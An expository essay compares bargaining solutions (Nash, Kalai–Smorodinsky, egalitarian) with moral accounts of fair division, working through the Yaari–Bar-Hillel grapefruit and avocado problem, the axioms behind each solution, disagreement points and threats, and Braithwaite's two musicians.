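# Bargaining solutions and moral accounts of fair division

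## Two ways to say what a fair division is

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how people divide the gains from an agreement when all of them would do worse without one. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave as examples an employer and a labour union, two trading states, and a single seller facing a single buyer. The theory's main products are bargaining solutions, formal rules that pick one agreement from all those open to the parties.

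Distributive justice is a much older subject than bargaining theory. It is the part of moral and political philosophy that deals with what people ought to receive, whether based on need, on what they have done, or in equal shares. Since the 1950s, philosophers and economists have argued over whether a bargaining solution can also serve as a standard of justice.

### The fruit problem

Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, ask how a shipment of 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados should be divided between two men, Jones and Smith, for the division to be just. Doctors have found that Jones's body draws 100 milligrams of a "vitamin F" from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's body draws 50 milligrams from each grapefruit and each avocado. Both men want the fruit only for the vitamin, and more of it is always better. Both know these facts, neither has a prior claim to the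 fruit, and they cannot trade afterwards.

In another version of the problem, Smith's body draws only 20 milligrams from each fruit, and nothing else changes. The table shows what some divisions yield in the 50 mg and 20 mg versions.

| Jones gets | Smith gets | Jones's vitamin (mg) | Smith's vitamin, 50 mg version | Smith's vitamin, 20 mg version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 6 grapefruit, 6 avocados | 600 | 600 | 240 |
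| nothing | everything | 0 | 1200 | 480 |
| 4 grapefruit | 8 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 400 | 1000 | 400 |
| 6 grapefruit | 6 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 600 | 900 | 360 |
| 8 grapefruit | 4 grapefruit, 12 avocados | 800 | 800 | 320 |
| 12 grapefruit | 12 avocados | 1200 | 600 | 240 |

### From fruit to a bargaining problem

To turn the story into a bargaining problem, one replaces each division of fruit with a pair of numbers, Jones's utility and Smith's utility. Here the milligrams serve as utilities. The feasible set is the set of all pairs the two men can reach by agreement.

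Some of these agreements waste fruit. Under the even split in the top row, Jones holds six avocados that do nothing for him. If he hands them over, Smith gains 300 milligrams in the 50 mg version and Jones loses nothing. An agreement is efficient when no such improvement remains, that is, when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Efficiency therefore requires that all the avocados go to Smith, and the only open question is how many grapefruit go to Jones. Call that number g. Jones gets 100g. Smith gets 600 from the avocados and 50 from each of the remaining 12 − g grapefruit. The efficient pairs are

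(100g, 1200 − 50g), with g anywhere from 0 to 12.

In the 20 mg version they are (100g, 480 − 20g). On a graph with Jones's utility along the bottom and Smith's up the side, the efficient pairs of the 50 mg version form a straight line from (0, 1200) to (1200, 600). If the men may also throw fruit away, the feasible set is the area under that line, down to the horizontal axis. Fruit can be divided into fractions, but the line would have no gaps even if it couldn't, because Nash lets the parties agree on lotteries. A coin toss that gives Jones either all the grapefruit or none gives him 600 milligrams on average and Smith 900, the same pair as when Jones gets six grapefruit for certain.

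A bargaining problem has one more ingredient, the disagreement point, which records what each party gets if they reach no agreement. The fruit story has none. It does not say what happens if Jones and Smith quarrel, so the analyst must add something. Yaari and Bar-Hillel try three possibilities:

- Nobody gets any fruit, which puts the disagreement point at (0, 0). They call this "bargaining from zero".
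- Each man gets half of everything, which puts it at (600, 600), or at (600, 240) in the 20 mg version.
- Each man gets only the fruit that is of no use to the other. Smith then has the avocados and Jones has nothing, which puts it at (0, 600), or at (0, 240).

Nash measured utility on the scale that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had introduced in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, which represents a person's choices among gambles. If Jones finds 600 milligrams for certain as good as a coin toss between 1200 and nothing, then his utility for 600 is halfway between his utilities for 1200 and nothing. But his choices don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. If u represents his preferences, so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. Nash set the utility of the disagreement point to zero, which fixes b, but he did not fix a.

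In the fruit example, 480 − 20g is exactly 0.4 times 1200 − 50g for every g, so Smith's utilities in the 20 mg version are his utilities in the 50 mg version expressed in a different unit. All three disagreement points shrink by the same factor. For anyone who regards the unit as arbitrary, as Nash did, the two versions are the same bargaining problem.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel read the numbers differently. A milligram is the same quantity in Smith's body as in Jones's, so the fall from 50 to 20 is a real misfortune for Smith, and we can say that when Jones gets eight grapefruit, the two men are level in one version and far apart in the other. Judging whether one person's gain in wellbeing is larger than, smaller than or equal to another's is called an interpersonal comparison. Such comparisons are usually harder than the vitamin example suggests. Even here, the milligrams measure only what each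 man absorbs, so Yaari and Bar-Hillel need further assumptions to say that equal amounts do the two men equal good. They stipulate that nothing except the vitamin matters to either man, and they assume that the amounts are small enough for each extra milligram to do about as much good as the one before.

### What each approach takes as input

To apply a bargaining solution, as Yaari and Bar-Hillel describe it, one translates every possible division into a pair of utilities, chooses one pair from the resulting set, and translates that pair back into a division of the fruit. The choice depends only on these utilities, so two problems with the same feasible set and the same disagreement point must get the same pair, whatever the utilities stand for.

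If Smith had picked all 24 pieces of fruit while Jones slept, every division would still yield the same milligrams, so the feasible set would not change. Smith's work could affect the result only through the disagreement point, for instance if he would keep the fruit should talks fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* classes Nash's framework as welfarist. Welfarism is the view that the justice of a division depends only on the utilities it yields. The entry counts this as a weakness in a theory of justice, because utility levels leave out basic physical facts about an allocation, such as whether trade among people who began with equal budgets could have produced it.

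A moral account begins with the reason one person should get more than another. On an account of need, a person has a claim to what health or a decent life requires. On an account of desert, a person has a claim in return for what they have done, such as effort or contribution. On an account of equality, everyone gets the same.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel connect these ideas with the simple condition of equal treatment of equals, which requires that two people with the same relevant characteristics receive the same share. It is hard to say which characteristics are relevant. They collect six possible reasons to depart from equal shares from the philosophical literature: differences in needs, tastes, beliefs, endowments, effort or contribution, and rights. The fruit problem as they pose it rules out contribution and rights, since nobody produced or owns the fruit. It includes a difference in need,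 although the same numbers could just as well describe what each man likes.

Moral accounts can be as mathematical as bargaining solutions. Maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off party as well off as possible, also uses the milligram totals. But it requires totals that are comparable between people, and it doesn't use a disagreement point.

### Prediction, arbitration and behaviour

Writers on fair division often fail to distinguish what rational bargainers would agree on, what an impartial arbitrator should choose, and what an observed agent does.

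Nash mainly addressed rational agreement. By a "solution" he meant the amount of satisfaction each party should expect from the chance to bargain. He assumed that both parties are highly rational, have equal bargaining skill, and fully know each other's tastes. These are the assumptions of an idealised forecast. Yet he also wrote that the solution stands for the agreements that the two might accept as "fair bargains", and "should expect" can easily be read as a claim about what each party is entitled to. The assumption of equal skill shows why that reading is risky. If Jones were the sharper negotiator, a good forecast would give him more fruit, but it is hard to see why justice would require that he get more.

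*Fair Bargains*, a paper on distributive justice and Nash's theory, treats the theory as one of fair arbitration, in which an arbitrator outside the dispute has to justify a choice to both sides. It proposes that an arbitrator who is willing to compare persons should apply the Suppes-Sen principle to the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Under this principle, one agreement ranks above another if it is at least as good for each party and better for at least one, either as the agreements stand or after the parties' positions in one of them are swapped.

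In the 50 mg version with disagreement at zero, giving Jones six grapefruit yields the pair (600, 900), and giving him all twelve yields (1200, 600). Each division gives one man 600, but the other gets 900 under the first and 1200 under the second. An arbitrator who does not care which man gets which amount will therefore prefer to give Jones all twelve. Smith, as a bargainer, has no reason to agree, because he would lose 300 milligrams. The same reasoning eliminates every efficient division that gives Jones fewer than eight grapefruit, but it cannot rank those that give him eight to twelve, so the arbitrator needs a further principle to choose among them.

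The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) points out that good arguments for a solution do not show that real claimants would tend to follow it, since a typical bargaining problem has many stable outcomes and each favours somebody. The entry describes an evolutionary model that the philosopher Brian Skyrms used to address this gap. Agents meet in pairs and each claims a third, a half or two thirds of a good. They receive what they claim if the two claims total no more than the whole good, and nothing otherwise. Strategies that earn more spread through the population, and from most starting mixtures everyone ends up claiming half. Nobody in the model reasons about fairness or consults an arbitrator, so an equal split by itself is poor evidence that the agents hold a principle of equality.

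Survey answers fall somewhere between arbitration and behaviour. Yaari and Bar-Hillel mostly surveyed applicants to the Hebrew University. They asked some how they would divide the fruit, and others how Jones and Smith would divide it if both men were committed to a just division. The wording made almost no difference to the answers, but both versions presuppose a wish to be just. The researchers acknowledged that they had no evidence that respondents would choose the same division in real life, but argued that a study of justice should rely on people's considered answers rather than their conduct.

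Different rules can pick the same division, so a single choice rarely identifies the rule that a person or machine is following. A better test is to change one feature, such as the 50 milligrams in Smith's case, and see whether the division changes. An agent tracks a notion of fairness such as need if it changes the division when, and only when, the feature relevant to that notion changes.

### From Nash to Kalai

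Von Neumann and Morgenstern had worked out what a two-person game is worth to each player, but only for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In 1950, Nash extended the idea to situations in which both sides can gain. He wrote down a few conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Most later work on bargaining solutions has used the same method.

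Philosophers took up the theory quickly. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) used game theory to arbitrate between two neighbours, a classical pianist and a jazz trumpeter, who disturb each other when they play. He was the first professional philosopher to apply game theory formally to an ethical problem, and he conjectured that it might transform moral philosophy as statistics had transformed the social sciences.

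John Rawls rejected the approach in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. In the revised edition, Rawls (1999) objects that Braithwaite's arbitration favours the trumpeter because the trumpeter minds the noise less and so has less to fear if bargaining breaks down. "To each according to his threat advantage", he writes, is not a conception of justice. In his view, a theory of bargaining can explain fairness only if the bargaining starts from a morally acceptable position.

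Economists meanwhile disputed Nash's conditions. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of them and arrived at a different rule, which Howard Raiffa had sketched in 1953. They objected that Nash's solution ignores how much each party gives up, relative to the other, to reach a compromise. They presented their axioms as a description of how players behave, although their objection sounds like one about fairness.

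Two years later, Kalai (1977) put interpersonal utility comparisons in the subtitle of *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. *Fair Bargains* credits this work with the egalitarian solution, which requires comparing the size of Smith's gain with the size of Jones's. Nash had deliberately avoided requiring such comparisons.

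## How the three bargaining solutions divide

The three best-known bargaining solutions divide the fruit differently in the 20 mg version of the problem, even when both men start from nothing. The Nash solution gives Jones all 12 grapefruit, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 8, and the egalitarian solution gives him 4. In each case, Smith gets all the avocados and any remaining grapefruit.

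Economists describe all three in the same notation. S is the feasible set, d = (d₁, d₂) is the disagreement point, and F(S, d) is the pair of utilities that a solution F picks. If Jones (party 1) and Smith (party 2) agree on the pair (u₁, u₂), Jones gains u₁ − d₁ and Smith gains u₂ − d₂. Because d is (0, 0) here, their gains equal their utilities. The efficient pairs are still (100g, 480 − 20g), where g is the number of grapefruit Jones gets.

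The case for each solution rests on axioms, which are properties someone might want a solution to have. A characterisation result lists some axioms and proves that only one solution satisfies them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an axiom need not be desirable in every application. Someone who rejects one of the axioms can therefore accept the proof without accepting the solution.

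### The Nash solution

The Nash solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the gains,

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement would. In the fruit problem the product is

100g × (480 − 20g) = 2000 × g × (24 − g).

Here g is the number of grapefruit Jones gets, and 24 − g is the number of pieces of fruit Smith gets. The product of two numbers that add up to 24 is largest when both are 12, so Jones gets all the grapefruit and Smith gets all the avocados. The utilities are (1200, 240) and their product is 288,000. The product would be 256,000 if Jones got 8 grapefruit and 160,000 if Jones got 4. The milligrams per piece appear only in the factor of 2000, which does not change where the maximum lies.

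Nash derived this rule from four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The solution always picks an efficient agreement. In symbols, if F(S, d) = u, then S contains no v other than u with v₁ ≥ u₁ and v₂ ≥ u₂. Nash himself assumed only weak efficiency, which rules out an agreement if some other agreement is better for both.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping the parties' utilities leaves S and d unchanged, the parties get equal utilities, F₁ = F₂. Nash used this axiom to express equal bargaining skill.
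- **Scale invariance.** Changing the unit or the zero of a party's utility changes the numbers but not the agreement. If each uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ positive, then each Fᵢ becomes aᵢFᵢ + bᵢ.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Removing agreements that the parties did not choose makes no difference to their choice. If S is part of a larger set T, the disagreement point is the same in both, and F(T, d) lies in S, then F(S, d) = F(T, d).

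Nash defended the last axiom with a thought experiment. Suppose two rational people would settle on a certain bargain if they could choose any bargain in T. If S contains that bargain, they should be willing to promise each other not to pursue any agreement outside S. The promise reduces their problem from T to S, and they lose nothing by making it.

A small change to the fruit story shows how the axioms lead to the product. Suppose Jones's body could also draw 100 milligrams from each avocado. Each fruit would then be worth 100 to Jones and 20 to Smith, and the efficient pairs would form a straight line from (0, 480) to (2400, 0). Call this larger feasible set T. If we measure Jones's utility in units of 1200 and Smith's in units of 240, the line runs from (0, 2) to (2, 0), and swapping the two men leaves it unchanged. Symmetry and efficiency then pick (1, 1), which is (1200, 240) in the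 original units. In the real problem Jones cannot use avocados, so the feasible set S is smaller than T, but it still contains (1200, 240) because Jones can reach 1200 with the 12 grapefruit. Independence of irrelevant alternatives therefore requires the same pair in S.

Nash's general proof works the same way. He rescales the utilities so that the pair with the largest product becomes (1, 1). No feasible pair then adds up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric set whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. By symmetry and efficiency, the solution for that larger set is (1, 1), and by independence it is also the solution for the original set.

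Hervé Moulin later found a shorter list of axioms, as Rachmilevitch recounts in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*. He kept independence of irrelevant alternatives and replaced the other three axioms with midpoint domination, which requires that each party get at least the average of its best and worst payoffs. This is what each could expect if a coin toss decided who got everything. In T these averages are 1200 for Jones and 240 for Smith. That pair is efficient, so midpoint domination rules out every other choice in T, and independence again requires the same choice in the original problem.

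Dropping symmetry has a milder effect than one might expect. Kıbrıs reports that the remaining three axioms single out the weighted Nash solutions, which maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p),

where p stands for the first party's bargaining power. In the fruit problem Jones gets 24p grapefruit, up to the limit of 12. If Smith has twice Jones's power, p is 1/3 and Jones gets 8.

Models of haggling gave the Nash solution further support. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 game, two players take turns proposing how to split a good, and the other player accepts or makes a counter-offer in the next period. Delay hurts both players, and Rubinstein proved that the game has only one equilibrium in which every threat is credible. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that this equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. Nash had built a different strategic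 model with a similar result in 1953. Thomson and Lensberg (1989), in *Axiomatic theory of bargaining with a fixed number of agents*, say that this model and the elegance of Nash's axioms led many economists to regard his solution as the main or even the only one until the mid-1970s.

### The case for monotonicity

Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers to call independence of irrelevant alternatives "contraction independence", because the usual name implies that the lost agreements are irrelevant. Nash, who had no name for the axiom, expressed misgivings about it in 1953. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957 that it applies even when the lost agreements all favoured the same party.

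The move from T to S in the fruit story is such a case. When Jones loses the use of the avocados, the most he could get falls from 2400 to 1200, while Smith's maximum stays at 480. Yet the Nash solution gives both men what it gave them before. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) objects more generally that the axiom keeps a solution from reflecting shifts in bargaining power. A defender of Nash can reply that Jones was never going to get 2400, so losing the chance of it should not weaken his position.

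Kalai and Smorodinsky looked at what happens when a feasible set grows. Suppose two parties can reach the payoffs (0, 1), (1, 0), (3/4, 3/4), the disagreement point (0, 0), and any lottery among these. This set is symmetric, so the Nash solution gives each party 0.75. Now replace (3/4, 3/4) with (1, 0.7). The upper edge of the new set runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7), so if the first party gets x, the second can get up to 1 − 0.3x. For every positive x, this is more than the second party could have had in the old problem. At x = 0.75, for example, its maximum rises from 0.75 to 0.775.

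The second party nevertheless loses under the Nash solution. The product x(1 − 0.3x) is still increasing when x reaches 1, so the solution moves to (1, 0.7), where the product is 0.7, up from 0.5625 at the old agreement. The first party's utility rises from 0.75 to 1, and the second party's falls from 0.75 to 0.7.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed an axiom, **individual monotonicity**, that forbids this. It uses the ideal point a = (a₁, a₂), where aᵢ is the highest utility party i could get if the other party received only its disagreement utility. The axiom requires that a party not lose when the feasible set grows and the other party's ideal utility stays the same. In symbols, if S is a subset of T, d is the same in both, and aⱼ(S, d) = aⱼ(T, d) for the other party j, then Fᵢ(S, d) ≤ Fᵢ(T, d).

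### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The rule that satisfies this axiom gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂).

It picks the best agreement that meets this condition. On a graph, this is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point towards the ideal point reaches the edge of the feasible set.

In the fruit problem, Jones could get at most 1200, from all the grapefruit, and Smith could get at most 480, from all the fruit. The ideal point is therefore (1200, 480), and the two fractions are equal when

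100g / 1200 = (480 − 20g) / 480,

which simplifies to g/12 = 1 − g/24. The answer is g = 8. The utilities are (800, 320), and each man has two thirds of his maximum.

In the problem that grew, both ideal utilities are 1 before and after the change. The solution starts at (0.75, 0.75), as Nash's does, and moves to the point where x = 1 − 0.3x. Both parties then get 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that their rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and individual monotonicity. The fruit problem again shows why. If Jones's utility is measured in units of 1200 and Smith's in units of 480, each man's ideal is 1 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky point is (2/3, 2/3). A smaller problem, the hull of (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2/3, 2/3), is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency require (2/3, 2/3) there. The fruit problem contains the smaller one and has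 the same ideal point, so individual monotonicity guarantees each man at least 2/3. Because (2/3, 2/3) is also efficient in the fruit problem, neither man can get more than 2/3 unless the other gets less, so the rule must choose (2/3, 2/3).

This argument compares only problems with the same ideal point. As Kıbrıs notes, Alvin Roth observed in 1979 that a weaker axiom limited to such comparisons is therefore enough for the proof.

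Individual monotonicity protects a party only while the other party's ideal utility stays the same. In the variant in which Jones can use avocados, his ideal rises from 1200 to 2400, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (800, 320) to (1200, 240). Smith loses 80 milligrams because Jones can now digest more kinds of fruit, even though every earlier agreement is still available to the two men.

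### The egalitarian solution

Under the egalitarian solution both parties gain the same amount,

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂,

and that amount is as large as the feasible set allows. In the fruit problem the condition is 100g = 480 − 20g, so 120g = 480 and g = 4. Both men get 400 milligrams. If Jones could use avocados, the men would still get 400 each, since a piece of fruit would still be worth 100 to Jones and 20 to Smith.

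The axiom behind this stability is **strong monotonicity**, which requires that no party lose when the feasible set grows, whatever happens to the ideal point. In symbols, if S is contained in T and d is the same in both, then F₁(S, d) ≤ F₁(T, d) and F₂(S, d) ≤ F₂(T, d). Kalai's 1977 result, as Kıbrıs states it, is that only the egalitarian solution satisfies weak efficiency, symmetry, strong monotonicity and translation invariance. Translation invariance, a weaker form of scale invariance, requires the outcome to stay the same when the zero of a party's utility changes, but not when its unit changes.

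The proof is shorter than the other two because it does not rescale anything. The square with corners (0, 0), (400, 0), (0, 400) and (400, 400) lies inside the feasible set of the fruit problem. The square is symmetric, and (400, 400) is the only symmetric pair in it that is weakly efficient. By strong monotonicity, each man still gets at least 400 when the square is expanded to the full feasible set. The pair (400, 400) is efficient in the full set, so neither man can get more without reducing the other's amount.

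Eight years later, *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) extended the rule to larger games, in which any subgroup of the players can also cooperate on its own. Samet and Kalai described the rule's principle as equal compensation for cooperating, with utilities compared between players.

### Changing the unit of Smith's utility

Multiplying all of Smith's utilities by five and leaving Jones's unchanged shows which solutions depend on such comparisons. The efficient pairs become (100g, 2400 − 100g). The Nash product becomes 10,000 × g × (24 − g), which is still largest at g = 12. Smith's ideal becomes 2400, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky condition becomes 100g/1200 = (2400 − 100g)/2400, which simplifies to g/12 = 1 − g/24 as before. The egalitarian condition becomes 100g = 2400 − 100g, which changes its answer to g = 12.

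| Solution | Grapefruit for Jones | Utilities (Jones, Smith) | Grapefruit for Jones, Smith's utility × 5 | Utilities, Smith's × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 12 | (1200, 240) | 12 | (1200, 1200) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 8 | (800, 320) | 8 | (800, 1600) |
| Egalitarian | 4 | (400, 400) | 12 | (1200, 1200) |

If the factor of five only changes the unit, the fruit and the men are the same as before, yet the egalitarian solution moves eight grapefruit from Smith to Jones. Using it therefore requires choosing the right unit, and that choice is an interpersonal comparison because it sets how much one point of Smith's utility counts against one point of Jones's. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not require this choice. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen ways to split a cake* quotes a standard microeconomics textbook as saying that a solution with this kind of invariance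 to units "does not in any way involve interpersonal comparisons of utilities". The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does give Smith and Jones the same fraction of their own maximums, two thirds, but these fractions have no unit, so matching them does not compare amounts of wellbeing.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not use comparisons of utility between people, even when such comparisons are available. The 50 mg and 20 mg versions of the fruit problem differ only in the scale of Smith's utility, because his body absorbs less from each piece of fruit in the 20 mg version. If both men start from nothing, the Nash solution therefore gives Jones 12 grapefruit in both versions, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives him 8 in both. The egalitarian solution gives Jones 8 grapefruit in the 50 mg version but only 4 in the 20 mg version, leaving more for Smith.

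The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions still depend on more than how each party ranks the agreements. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides bargain over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on European goods, and both get nothing if talks fail. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the country's is t, all three solutions set the tariff at 1/2. If the country's utility is instead the square root of t, it ranks tariffs exactly as before but is averse to risk, so a guaranteed tariff of 1/4 is as good for it as an even chance of 1 or 0. The Nash solution then sets the tariff at 1/3, and the other two set it at about 0.38. Kıbrıs cites a general result that, under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a party does better when its opponent is more averse to risk.

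Parties therefore have a reason to hide their caution. As Kıbrıs reports, Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that under the Nash solution each party does best to claim the least cautious utility function that fits its ranking, whatever the other party claims. If both do this when dividing a single good, an arbitrator who applies the Nash solution to their claims will give each of them half.

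Using rankings alone would remove the incentive to misstate attitudes to risk, but would leave almost no rules to choose from. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that, with two parties and infinitely many possible agreements, any rule that depends only on rankings either lets the same party dictate every time or always picks disagreement.

### What each solution gives up

The table shows which axioms each solution satisfies.

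| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes, with two parties | weak form only |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | yes | no | yes |
| Individual monotonicity | no | yes | yes |
| Strong monotonicity | no | no | yes |

Rachmilevitch explains that a solution satisfying weak efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance cannot satisfy both independence and monotonicity. Only the Nash solution combines those three axioms with independence, and only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution combines them with individual monotonicity. Without scale invariance, a solution can satisfy both, as the egalitarian solution does.

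Rachmilevitch considers a compromise in which each party gets at least the smaller of the amounts that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would give it. In the fruit problem, this allows Jones anything from 8 to 12 grapefruit. But adding independence leaves only the Nash solution, and adding individual monotonicity leaves only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

The egalitarian solution can also waste goods. Suppose Smith's body drew 120 milligrams from each piece of fruit. The avocados alone would give him 1440, but Jones cannot get more than 1200 from all the grapefruit. To keep the gains equal, the solution gives Jones the 12 grapefruit, gives Smith 10 avocados, and leaves two avocados unused. This is weakly efficient, because no agreement is better for both men, but Smith could have the two avocados without Jones losing anything.

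Leximin, a version of the rule, avoids the waste by giving Smith the two avocados, but it no longer satisfies strong monotonicity, so someone can lose when the feasible set grows. If Jones also became able to draw 100 milligrams from avocados, the men could reach equal gains of about 1309 each. Leximin would choose those gains, and Smith would drop from 1440 to 1309.

Jones, too, has a complaint about the egalitarian solution in the 20 mg version, because it gives him 400 milligrams, while a coin toss for all the fruit would give him 600 on average. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions always give each party at least the average result of such a toss, a property called midpoint domination.

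With more than two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can be inefficient too. Suppose three parties start from (0, 0, 0) and can reach (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), any lottery between these, and anything worse. Each party's ideal is 1, but the first two parties' payoffs can total at most 1, so the largest fraction of their ideals that all three can get is one half, and the solution gives (1/2, 1/2, 1/2). The third party could have 1 without any loss to the others. No other formula can fix this completely, because with three or more parties, no solution satisfies efficiency, symmetry and even the weaker form of monotonicity in every bargaining problem.

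### Resemblances to moral ideas

The Nash solution multiplies gains, so it looks like a compromise between the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of utilities, and the egalitarian solution. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, makes this idea precise by showing that, among continuous, scale-invariant solutions for two parties, only Nash's always gives each party at least the smaller of its utilitarian and egalitarian amounts. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails this test in the fruit problem if we multiply Smith's utility by four. The utilitarian rule then gives Jones 12 grapefruit and the egalitarian solution gives him 10⅔, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives him 8.

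The Nash solution may not look like a compromise if we measure wellbeing in actual milligrams. In the 20 mg version, the utilitarian rule gives Jones all 12 grapefruit, because he gets five times as many milligrams from each one as Smith does. The Nash solution does the same, which leaves Smith with 240 milligrams, the least he can get under any efficient division. John Harsanyi showed in 1959 that one can always rescale the utilities so that the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian points coincide. Here that means multiplying Smith's milligrams by five. Every efficient division then has the same total, 2400, and both the Nash and egalitarian solutions give each man 1200. But this factor comes from the shape of the feasible set, so it isn't evidence that a milligram does Smith five times as much good as it does Jones. Rachmilevitch also proved that with three or more parties no scale-invariant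 solution can keep the guarantee.

In *Axiomatic bargaining* (1988), Moulin describes relative egalitarianism, a moral idea close to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. It selects the efficient division that gives everyone the same fraction of the utility they would get from consuming the whole bundle alone. In the fruit problem, where both men start from nothing, this is the same calculation. But the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution counts gains from the disagreement point, so the two rules can give different divisions when that point moves. It is also doubtful that equal fractions amount to equal satisfaction. Smith's poor absorption lowers what he gets and what he could have got in the same proportion, so he counts as just as satisfied with 320 milligrams as Jones does with 800. Someone who thinks need is a reason for giving more would say that the formula leaves out Smith's misfortune.

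Writers often link the egalitarian solution to Rawls, and the economist Ismail Saglam describes it as the solution that Rawls recommended in 1971. In the 20 mg version of the fruit problem, the egalitarian solution and maximin both give Jones 4 grapefruit if both men start from nothing. But unlike maximin, the egalitarian solution depends on the disagreement point. If Smith would keep the avocados when talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, 240), and equal gains require 100g = 240 − 20g. Jones then gets 2 grapefruit and 200 milligrams, compared with 440 for Smith, whereas maximin still gives Jones 4 grapefruit. Rawls also applied his principle to social institutions and measured people's positions by primary goods such as income, wealth and opportunities, whereas the egalitarian solution uses utilities. The egalitarian solution doesn't necessarily divide goods equally either, since it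 gives Smith 20 of the 24 pieces of fruit when both men start from nothing.

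## Starting points, threats and the claim to be just

Suppose Anna and Ben can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Both value money linearly, meaning each extra dollar is worth as much to them as the one before. If they fail to agree, Anna gets $40 from another source and Ben gets nothing. All three bargaining solutions give Anna $70 and Ben $30.

An agreement adds only $60 to what the two would have without one, and the egalitarian solution gives each of them half of that. The Nash solution maximizes (x − 40)(100 − x), where x is Anna's share, and so also gives her $70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain, which is $60 for both, so each again gains $30. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions always coincide when two parties divide gains that can pass between them like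 money. Ben gets $30 under all three solutions.

More generally, if Anna would get a dollars without an agreement and Ben would get b, Anna's share is (100 + a − b)/2. Her share rises by 50 cents for each extra dollar she can fall back on and for each dollar Ben would lose without an agreement. Suppose Anna has no other source of money but can destroy $40 of Ben's savings if he refuses her terms. The disagreement point is (0, −40), and she again gets $70.

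The main moral objection to using these solutions as standards of justice is that they give more to whoever has the better fallback. Whether that is a fault depends on where Anna's $40 comes from. If another customer has offered her $40 for the time she would spend working with Ben, and she earned the offer through years of training, she has a good case for receiving $40 before the two split the rest. Her case is weaker if she got the offer because the customer is her uncle, and she has no case if she got it by frightening away the customers who would have hired Ben. The disagreement point is (40, 0) in all three cases, so each solution gives the same division in all of them.

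Ben's poverty may reduce his share further, because people with nothing are often cautious about gambles they cannot afford to lose. If Ben's utility for money is its square root, the Nash solution gives him $20 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about $23.

### Braithwaite's two musicians

The same problem arises when the parties divide time instead of money. In the case that Braithwaite arbitrated, Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. They live in separate flats in a house where, according to The Spectator (1955), any sound louder than conversation carries. They share the same single free hour each day.

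Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa later converted Braithwaite's figures into the utilities below, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. The two players' utilities are not in a common unit.

| What happens in the hour | Luke | Matthew |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays alone | 1 | 2/9 |
| Matthew plays alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Neither plays | 1/6 | 0 |
| Both play | 0 | 1/9 |

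Luke's worst outcome is both men playing at once, while Matthew's is silence. Braithwaite assumed that both would play if they reached no agreement, and he recommended that Matthew play 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke plays.

Braithwaite needed a common unit to compare Matthew's utility with Luke's. Suppes (1958) explains in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* how he chose one. A player's prudential strategy guarantees him as much as possible whatever the other does. His counter-prudential strategy keeps the other player's best possible result as low as possible. Braithwaite assumed that each man would gain the same amount by switching from his prudential to his counter-prudential strategy while the other kept to his prudential one. With the utilities in the table, this makes one unit of Matthew's utility equal to 6/5 of a unit of Luke's.

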